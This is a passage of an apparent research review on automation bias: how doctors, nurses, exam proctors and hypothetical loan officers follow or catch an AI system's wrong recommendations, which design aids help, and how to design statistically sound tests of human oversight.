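Shaw and Nave found that people did much better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty, with a Cohen's h of 0.81. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. A gap of this size would be, for example, 86% right answers with an accurate AI and 50% with a faulty one. Using the AI also made participants more confident, even after it had made errors. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability were more likely to follow the AI.

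The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for each right answer along with feedback. Both changes affected people's overall performance, but a faulty AI lowered accuracy in every condition.

The experiments show that people's answers depended heavily on the AI's. It is harder to tell whether people surrendered their judgment, because someone who checks an answer carefully and misses the mistake scores the same as someone who does not check at all. Morey and his colleagues also saw nurses follow wrong predictions, but concluded that the nurses were still thinking, only differently. Researchers cannot decide between these accounts from accuracy alone, which matters because the two problems call for different remedies.

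The result for confidence suggests that a wrong recommendation may leave staff feeling surer than before, so an organisation may not be able to rely on them to look again whenever they feel unsure. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, an experiment on diagnosing autism in children, is consistent with this. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested an incorrect one, and their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. They also reported more confidence with the system than without it, though that difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

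### Professionals who reject wrong advice

Some studies have found much more resistance to wrong recommendations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. Of the 5,264 diagnoses made with the system's help, 32 (0.6%) became less accurate, and only 12 (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

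The 0.2% figure is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong. It made 120 wrong predictions, and if all 12 harmful cases came from these, as the definition suggests, one wrong prediction in ten harmed a diagnosis. The AI's error rate therefore affects comparisons with other trials. CORA's errors led physicians to give up a right answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, about ten times the pathologists' rate. As a share of wrong recommendations, the rates are much closer, at 18% (17 of 92) for the physicians and 10% (12 of 120) for the pathologists.

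Even so, 10% is a good result. An earlier section argued that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right, but these pathologists saw wrong predictions in only about 2% of cases and were mostly not led into error by them. This does not show that they corrected the AI's errors, because some of them may have been wrong without the AI as well. They were also in a trial, and people may check less carefully after months of routine work.

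Another study of pathologists had a worse outcome. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise theirs. Across 560 assessments, they changed sides to agree with the AI 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but this again counts every assessment, including those where the AI's advice was correct, so it doesn't measure the share of the AI's errors that people followed.

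Professional training may explain some of the resistance. In a *Nature Medicine* study, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin disease with help from an AI tool. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts trusted explanations written by a language model whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing, while clinicians "were not tripped up" by incorrect help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's university department, is more cautious, saying that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

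The studies of physicians and nurses differed in their participants, tasks and errors, so their results do not really contradict each other. But they do show that no single figure describes how often professionals follow wrong advice. A hospital that wants to know how its staff would respond has to test them on its own cases.

### Overrides that lower accuracy

People can also reject advice they should have taken. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered 82.6% of 736 questions correctly. If they had accepted every answer CORA gave, they would have been right on 644, or 87.5%. They corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave wrong answers to 67 questions that CORA had answered correctly, mostly by keeping their own wrong answer after seeing CORA's. In six of those 67 cases, they must have started with the same right answer as CORA and then changed it, perhaps by a slip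 or on second thought.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision rather than tasks such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them used weaker systems than those now available.

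A later review in medicine, covering 52 clinical studies and published in 2025, had similar results. It found that physicians working with AI outperformed neither the AI alone nor whichever of the two was better, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. The magazine also reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

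As with officer A, people using an accurate system have many more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct an error. CORA gave seven right answers for each wrong one, so even physicians who corrected half of its errors would have lowered overall accuracy if they changed more than about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

There is still a case for giving the physicians a say, because without them nobody would have corrected those 31 errors. Whether the corrections outweigh the 67 spoiled answers depends on how the mistakes would affect patients, which exam questions can't measure.

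### What makes an error easier to catch?

Expertise has the most consistent support as a factor in whether people follow wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest comparison, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

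| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings with correct suggestions | Right ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. They also did slightly better when it was right, so they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more willing to override the AI.

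A smaller simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected people against automation bias. The more highly trained participants had about one eleventh the odds of the others. The paper notes that the sample was small and that larger studies should check the size of the effect.

Even very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Morey and his colleagues write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Experience can still help on average if individuals differ a great deal, so a bank should not assume that its longest-serving officer will catch the system's errors.

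The evidence on the effect of difficulty is less direct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This fits the result for CORA, where physicians caught no errors on questions they had first got wrong. But the nurses did badly on cases they found easy without AI. Seeing a wrong answer may therefore make an easy case harder, and how well people do without AI isn't enough to predict which errors they will catch.

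An error also seems harder to catch when it looks plausible. Physicians gave in to CORA's wrong answers far more often when a source seemed to support those answers, and members of the public found vague explanations of a skin diagnosis convincing. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were correct, which may have had a similar effect by giving the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but Dratsch and colleagues would have needed a comparison group without those ten to test this. This evidence is suggestive at best, and a firm test would randomly assign people to receive the same wrong recommendation with or without a persuasive source.

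Time pressure has had little effect on how often people follow errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, about 7% of assessments went from right to wrong with or without time pressure, although the experts' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. These figures are descriptive and come from few cases, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Shaw and Nave, with a larger sample, also found that a faulty AI did harm with and without time pressure.

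Neither experiment tested people who, like the loan officer, lack the time to read the whole file, so the results do not show that a bank can safely give its officers less time. But more time may not be enough. The participants in the Mars landing task had no time limit, and even the best informed of them accepted about 40% of the computer's wrong recommendations.

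## What helps people catch wrong recommendations?

Designers have tried to help people catch an AI system's errors by explaining its recommendations, showing how confident it is, asking people to decide first, or withholding some recommendations. Any of these aids can raise the correction rate just by making people override more often, so studies also need to report the false override rate. Most experiments report overall accuracy instead, but a company that runs an English exam has published both rates.

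### Requiring independent evidence

People take the Duolingo English Test on their own computers, and the results count towards university admissions and visas. Software flags anyone whose typing suggests they are copying text rather than composing it, and human proctors then review the recording. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes how Duolingo tested whether its proctors would reject false flags. The company added made-up flags to old sessions in which nobody had cheated, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the made-up flags, even though they consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks.

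Duolingo then rewrote the proctors' instructions without changing the software. The company now told proctors that an alert was only preliminary, that the decision was theirs, and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding the alert.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
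| Sensitivity (d') | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two with the usual formulas, assuming that every genuine alert was correct. They suggest that the proctors became both readier to reject alerts and better at telling genuine alerts from made-up ones. If they had only become readier to reject alerts, the rise in the rejection rate from 9% to 13% for genuine alerts would have come with a rise from 50% to about 59% for made-up ones. The remaining 12 points suggest that they also got better at telling the two apart, which makes sense if they were looking at the video more closely.

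This is Duolingo's own result, and it compares two studies run one after the other rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have changed in between. It also does not show how many real violations the proctors missed. Some of the additional genuine alerts they rejected may have involved test takers who did cheat. The experiment did not cover cheats whom the software never flagged, and a rule about upholding alerts gives proctors no reason to look for them.

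Whether the new instructions reduce mistakes overall depends on how common false alerts are. Proctors now correctly reject 21 more of every 100 false alerts, but they also wrongly reject four more of every 100 genuine ones. If genuine alerts outnumber false ones by more than about five to one, the new instructions cause more wrong decisions than they prevent. The company might still prefer them, because an honest person can lose a university place over a false accusation.

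Override counts can also mislead, according to Lee, because people sometimes override software that has detected something correctly. The exam software also flags headphones, and a proctor may reject the flag because the "headphones" are a hearing aid. The software has correctly spotted something that looks like headphones, but the rules allow it. If the proctor has only one button for both judgements, the company's records will show that the proctor caught an error when there was none. Lee therefore recommends asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether the rules were broken.

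### Explanations

An explanation should help people catch errors by giving them something to check. If the loan officer's screen shows that the system recommends refusal because the plumber's annual income is too low, she can check his income against his tax return.

A wrong recommendation can come with a true explanation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was accurate but irrelevant to the person's goal. For a man who wanted to become more flexible, the AI might recommend running over yoga because running would work him as hard as he could manage. To catch the mistake, the participant had to notice that this reason had nothing to do with flexibility, since checking whether it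 was true would not reveal the problem.

Explanations can also change how much evidence people want before they decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, imagine a forensic analyst who searches thousands of digital files for a suspect. If the system displays a match and highlights the evidence for it, the analyst may accept weaker evidence than she would if she were working alone. Her overall accuracy could stay the same despite this change if she missed fewer true matches but accepted more false ones.

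The researchers tested the idea on 290 members of the public with word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI help, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured each participant's criterion, which is how much evidence the person required before saying that a theme was present.

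| Kind of help | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Every kind of help that included a recommendation lowered the criterion, meaning that people were readier to say a theme was there, and the explained recommendation lowered it most. None of them significantly changed accuracy or d', so the explanations gave people no measurable help in judging the puzzles.

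The effect on errors could be considerable. People without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to report a theme. If the criterion of someone with a d' of 1.5 fell by 0.34 from that level, she would find 47% of real themes instead of 34%, but she would also report 6% of absent themes instead of 3%. This is arguably an improvement in a word puzzle, but the forensic analyst would falsely accuse twice as many of the innocent people she examines.

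Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the puzzles had a higher d' but no different criterion, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. They may be right, but all the participants were lay people doing a puzzle, so their conclusion needs testing on real analysts. The study shows that recommendations changed people's standards of evidence, but it counts a "hit" when someone finds a theme, not when they catch an AI error, so it doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations people rejected.

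Explanations had mixed effects in other experiments. Annotations made no significant difference to nurses who also saw a prediction, but a one-sentence explanation helped people in the Mars landing task who lacked background information. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict in results. The Mars explanation gave some participants facts they were missing, while everyone doing the word puzzle could already see all 16 words.

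### Reflection and reasons against the advice

If people accept recommendations because they don't think about them enough, a designer can try to make them think more. One approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts quick agreement, for example by showing people the AI's suggestion only when they ask for it. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", as Buçinca and colleagues describe it, goes further by waiting for the person's initial decision and then presenting evidence for and against it.

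The word-puzzle experiment partly tested such ideas. When people had a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations, their criterion fell by about as much as with the recommendation alone, so being able to consider alternatives apparently did not cancel the recommendation's influence. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept a criterion close to that of people without AI, and their d' improved most between the training and test rounds.

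This seems to conflict with the Duolingo result, where proctors saw the alert first and still became better at rejecting false ones. This may be because Duolingo required proctors to find evidence, whereas the puzzle participants could choose whether to explore alternatives. The proctors were also trained staff doing a familiar job. The two studies also measured different things, since a change in a person's average readiness to report a theme doesn't show how she treats wrong advice. An experiment that planted errors and randomly assigned people to required or optional counterarguments could resolve this apparent conflict.

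People also differ in how they respond to such prompts. According to Buçinca and colleagues, earlier studies found that cognitive forcing helps people more if they have a high "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Prompts may therefore be less useful to people who don't enjoy such thinking, although they may need the prompts most.

### Displayed confidence

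A displayed confidence level should help people see which recommendations to check most carefully. If the system shows 95% confidence in its recommendation on one loan application and 55% on another, the officer can spend most of her time on the second.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this kind of display in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for right answers. The AI, GPT-4o, gave the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often it was right. People classified 68.9% of statements correctly without the AI and 72.3% when they saw its probability. A simpler display with three levels did just as well, at 72.5%. No group saw just a verdict of "true" or "false",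 so the experiment cannot separate the value of showing the confidence level from the value of the advice itself.

Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain about than on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true. This is a sensible way to divide limited time, but it means that the AI's most confident errors get the least scrutiny.

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. Their confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect. Such a shift makes people's own doubt a poorer guide to when they should check. An officer who sees "95%"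 beside the plumber's refusal may feel surer of her own reading without having learned anything about his income.

Yet the fact-checkers gave confident advice too little weight. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better on average by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing the tendency to discount the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but discounted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own limits but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate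 themselves but be more open to it.

This result is consistent with the experiments in which people followed many of an AI's errors, largely because Agarwal and colleagues averaged over right and wrong advice, and confident advice was usually right. The same person can reject too much good advice and still follow many of the errors, as the physicians who used CORA did. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people also sometimes turn down accusations they should have believed. Duolingo's proctors made the opposite mistake and believed accusations they should have rejected. Their detector raised few alerts, which may have given them more reason to trust it.

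### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation has to work through the case herself. She can then treat a disagreement as a warning that either she or the AI is wrong.

Answering before seeing a recommendation can help people keep a right answer, but it does little for someone whose first answer was wrong. The physicians who used CORA always answered first, and they corrected its errors only where their own first answer had been right. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so it cannot show how many of those errors physicians would have corrected without answering first. A fair test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice, then compare how often each group corrects wrong advice and how often it overrides right advice.

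An organisation could also use a formula to combine a person's answer with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination would classify 75.3% of statements correctly, only slightly more than the 74.9% achieved when the AI settled the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its help. This evidence is indirect because participants had seen the AI's probability before giving their own assessment. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that people might exaggerate if they knew a formula would use their answers. For example, a bank officer who expects her score to be averaged with the system's could report 100% when she is only 80% sure.

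### Support that adapts to the person

No single aid suits everyone or every case, so Buçinca and colleagues built a system that chooses what help, if any, to give with each decision. In the exercise task, it could offer no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button to request the AI's suggestion. It chose based on how certain the AI was, what the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking.

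The researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded the results. They then used reinforcement learning, a method for learning which actions lead to good outcomes, to work out which kind of help to give in each situation. They trained one version to improve immediate accuracy and another to help people learn the task.

The researchers tested both kinds of support, one optimised for accuracy and one designed for learning, in experiments with 316 and 964 people. The AI was wrong on about 29% of questions. People who got the accuracy version did significantly better than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. They also did better than those who always got only an explanation and those who got randomly chosen support. According to Harvard's engineering school, people and AI together often outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. The learning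 version led to more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

The accuracy result is promising, but it does not show that people caught more errors. If the system holds back its recommendation when it is unsure, people see fewer wrong recommendations and will make fewer mistakes even if they are no better at recognising one. Researchers could compare how often people with adaptive and ordinary support corrected the wrong recommendations they saw, using equally difficult cases. They could also show both groups the same planted errors after a period with that support. If the adaptive group caught no more of them, the accuracy gain probably came from the system's choice of what to show.

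Adaptive support is also another system for an organisation to oversee. The loan officer would not know why one file had no recommendation and the next one did, and she could still be shown a wrong recommendation if the AI was confident in it. The method of Buçinca and colleagues learns from recorded decisions, so a bank could inspect the learned rules before using them on real applicants.

Letting the officer choose whether to ask for help may not work for everyone. In the system's training data, people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for help when it was optional, while those with a high need for cognition asked more than twice as often.

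### Advice on selected cases

Agarwal and colleagues asked when the AI should advise a person, when it should keep its advice back and when it should decide alone. They let V(x) stand for the share of statements that people classify correctly after learning that the AI gives a probability x of "true". The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To maximise accuracy, it should decide alone whenever

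V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance. When it gave 81%, the researchers predicted from the first stage of the experiment that people would be right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. The best rule was therefore to let people judge the statements to which the AI gave probabilities between 33% and 69%. The researchers tested this rule and four other arrangements in a second stage with new participants.

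| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI probability for each statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

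Dividing the cases so that people did not judge those where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people the AI's probability for every statement. Nearly all of the gain came from taking those cases away from people. Showing people the probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

The gain in accuracy comes with a loss of control. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o would have decided a little over half of the statements by itself and got roughly 15% of those wrong, with nobody able to correct them. Where a person has to make every decision, the experiment does not support hiding some of the advice, because showing the probability every time did about as well as any other arrangement tested.

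Other studies have found that holding information back can help. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which people made better decisions with a less precise AI, because a more precise one cut their effort by nearly 40%. In the fact-checking task, showing people the probability reduced their effort by only about a tenth, and the advice helped more than the lost effort hurt. An organisation deciding whether to withhold advice would therefore have to measure how much the advice reduces effort in its own work.

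Better AI further weakens the accuracy argument for human involvement. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Working alone with web access, the model was right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of decisions would leave people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy to 86.7%. These are predictions, not results from a new experiment, and some of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. But they suggest that an organisation that wants people to catch a strong system's errors will need a reason other than average accuracy, such as the harm a particular error can do.

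### What the aids cost

Careful checking takes time. In the word-puzzle experiment, people took an average of 28.9 seconds with a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. If the loan officer's twelve minutes per file grew in the same proportion, she would need about twenty. Some kinds of help save time but increase overreliance, and others do the reverse, according to *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023).

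People may also dislike checking. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make. Lee warns that constant approval requests can also backfire, because programmers who must approve every small change by a coding assistant end up clicking "yes" repeatedly.

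Lee recommends matching the effort to the stakes, so that reviewers slow down when a decision can affect someone's future. The bank could do this by requiring officers to find independent evidence before they refuse a loan, and letting them approve routine applications more quickly. That requirement would have helped the plumber, whose tax return was in the file. It would not help catch loans that the system wrongly recommends approving, so the bank would have to decide whether it could afford those errors.

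## How should a test of human control be designed?

An instruction that helped Duolingo's proctors reject false alerts may do nothing for loan officers, so a bank that adopts it has to test it on its own staff and files. Advice on such testing is scattered across medicine, security screening, driving research and statistics. NATO's Science and Technology Organization concluded from a symposium on information warfare that meaningful human control needed robust evaluation metrics. The main difficulty is that testing whether people catch an AI system's errors requires many errors, and a good system makes few.

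### Testing people and the AI together

The most explicit rules come from Joint Activity Testing, the method behind the study in which misleading predictions distorted nurses' judgement. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, present it as a basis for deciding whether to put an AI system into use. In AI Frontiers they reduce it to three rules:

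- Test the AI together with the people who will use it, because a test of the algorithm alone misses how it changes their decisions.
- Include a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails, and look at each group separately.
- Don't rely on fixing the faults that a test uncovers. Use the test to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected.

Reporting results separately for each group matters as much at a bank as in a hospital. Suppose 60% of a bank's applicants have steady salaries, 30% have recently changed jobs and 10% are self-employed. With the AI's help, officers correctly decide 97% of files in the first group, 82% in the second and 45% in the third. Alone, they correctly decide 85%, 80% and 75%. The AI raises the average from 82.5% to 87.3%, so a report that gave only the average would make the system look beneficial, even though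 self-employed applicants would get a wrong decision more than half the time.

The rule about fixing faults also affects which errors to plant. If a test shows that the system misreads quarterly income, the supplier can correct that, and the bank can warn its officers. The system's next serious error will probably be different. A test that contains only errors covered in training measures whether officers remember the training, so it should also include some they have not been told about.

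Morey and colleagues admit that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and takes considerable planning and expertise. They are building software to prepare test cases and writing a guide to simpler analyses, partly so that organisations can test a system before it becomes too costly to change.

### A fair comparison

A test also has to measure how people decide without the AI, to show what the AI changes. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues did this in the first of the five experiments in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024). Participants looked at cloudy images, each with ten letter-like shapes, and said whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. In the other four experiments, new participants did the same task with a mock AI, which drew a blue box around any shape it had supposedly identified as a T.

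Practice can bias the comparison between working with and without the AI, as it may have done in the triage testbed, where everyone worked alone first. An experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning half of the participants to start with the AI and the other half to start without it, and by rotating the cases between the two conditions.

The experimenter also needs correct answers that don't depend on the AI. The experts who determine those answers should work without seeing the AI's recommendations, which could sway them too, not only the participants.

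Matzen and colleagues simulated their AI's output to separate the effect of wrong recommendations from the effect of difficult cases, and this reason applies to most tests. A real system may go wrong mainly on unusual cases, where people might do badly even without a wrong recommendation. With simulated output, an experimenter can vary the recommendation on the same file, as in the test with the plumber's application.

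But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the system's own. A bank can reduce this problem by copying the kinds of mistake it finds in the system's past recommendations. It can't remove the problem completely, because it can copy only the kinds of mistake that somebody has discovered.

### Errors that people could catch

A test of officers' judgement needs errors that they can detect, like those in the Mars landing task. But some real errors will be undetectable, and a bank that leaves all of these out of the test will overestimate how well its applicants are protected. The bank can include a few undetectable errors and report them separately, to measure what the screen doesn't show.

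The test should also include both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Participants in the experiments by Matzen and colleagues found it much easier to notice that the AI had boxed the wrong shape than to find a T it had overlooked. A box shows people where to look, but without one they have to search the whole image. In lending, a wrong refusal that cites low income resembles the misplaced box, and a wrong approval that overlooks a forged payslip resembles the missing one. A bank that planted only wrong refusals might therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

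Another reason to vary the failures in a test is that people may become highly practised at a few types if the test keeps repeating them, as *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automation fails without warning, cautions. For example, an officer who has already seen three misread incomes will check every income after that.

The rest of the task should resemble the job. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that researchers often start with a feature they want to study and then choose the decision task ad hoc or even arbitrarily. It recommends starting with the task and the needs of the people who do it.

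Projects that build testbeds have listed what a test should reproduce. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), which compares testbeds for military research, recommends tasks with high "psychological fidelity", meaning they make the same mental demands as the real work. It also recommends that researchers be able to adjust difficulty, uncertainty, time pressure, the amount of information and the reliability of the data. STAR-SKY, an air force testbed described in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, adds workload, fatigue, trust and authority to the factors that researchers should study. For a bank, time is probably the most important of these factors. Officers who have twelve minutes for a file at work should have the same amount of time in the test.

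Test results also depend on who takes part. In the first experiment by Matzen and colleagues, 21 of 57 online participants clicked at random. The researchers removed them by checking overall accuracy and adding trials that told people which button to press. Working officers are less likely to click at random, but their effort still depends on what they gain from it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as an AI's errors become rarer. If a bank pays officers for each error they catch in the test but for each file they close at work, the test will measure what they can do rather than what they normally do.

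Finally, a test should record both how much control people have and how much they feel they have. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* calls for measures of process as well as outcome. For a loan officer, process measures could include which documents she opened and how long she spent on them. People's own accounts can be badly wrong. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

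### How many wrong recommendations does a test need?

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of wrong recommendations, however many right ones surround them. If each judgement is independent, the usual formula is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of wrong recommendations, p is the detection rate the researcher expects, and e is the margin of error she will accept. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. To estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points, she needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1², or about 81 wrong recommendations.

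If the system is wrong on 2% of files, a test needs about 4,050 files to include 81 errors. An officer who decides forty files a day would need just over 101 working days. Smaller tests give less precise estimates. Officer A's correction rate of 80%, which is based on 20 errors, has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way.

Comparing two arrangements requires a larger sample. To estimate the difference between two rates near 70% to within 10 points, the bank needs about 162 wrong recommendations in each arrangement, which is four times as many in total as it needs to estimate a single rate.

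These figures are too low when the same people judge several errors each, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. A careful officer will catch most of hers and a careless one will miss most of his. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. If each officer judges ten errors and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the 81 errors become 154. At the other extreme, a test that gave all 81 to one officer would say a lot about her and almost nothing about her colleagues.

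Different people can also make similar judgements. If every officer sees the same ten wrong recommendations, the result may depend on whether those ten were obvious. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes another cause in work on medical images. When many people see about the same share of positive cases in similar working conditions, they can develop the same bias. Their mistakes then coincide, and adding more people helps less than the formula suggests.

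### Do frequent errors make people more watchful?

Planting more errors saves time, but it may also make people look harder than they would if errors were rarer. If 20% of recommendations are wrong instead of 2%, the bank gets its 81 errors from 405 files instead of 4,050.

Research on visual search gives good reason to expect this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect, and many experiments have replicated it.

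The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians read mammograms either in an obvious experiment, where half the cases had cancer, or in what they believed was ordinary screening, where 1% did. They missed cancers in the screening that they found in the experiment. The two settings differed in other ways, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, according to the paper, because people would presumably try harder for patients they believed were real.

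People seem to miss rare targets partly because they become more reluctant to report anything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that both correct detections and false alarms fall when targets are rare. This is a change of criterion, meaning that people require more evidence before they report a target. The review adds that people also gather less evidence, because they look at fewer objects in each image.

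Signal detection theory shows how large the change could be. Suppose officer A keeps her sensitivity of 2.12 and always adopts the criterion that minimises her total number of mistakes. She will correct about 66% of the errors if 20% of recommendations are wrong, but only about 22% if 2% are wrong. Her correction rate in a test with many planted errors would then be three times her rate in practice, even though her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones had not changed. Real officers probably adjust less than this, because few of them know the exact error rate or aim only for accuracy.

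Matzen and colleagues directly tested the effect of rare AI errors, which are not quite the same as rare cancers. They varied the mock AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% while keeping the share of images with a T at 60%, so only the errors became rarer. People were less likely to notice the AI's errors when its accuracy was very high. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites a similar finding that people monitoring automated systems detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the work by hand.

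A test with frequent errors is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a bank's officers miss half of the errors when every fifth recommendation is wrong, they will probably miss at least half at work, where errors are rarer. If they catch 90% in the test, the bank still doesn't know how many they would catch at work.

One solution is to spread a realistic share of errors over many people. Eighty-one officers could each decide 50 files, one of which has a wrong recommendation. Each officer would judge only one wrong recommendation, so the analysis would not need to correct for repeated judgements. The bank would still have to pay for 4,050 decisions, which would take 810 hours at twelve minutes each.

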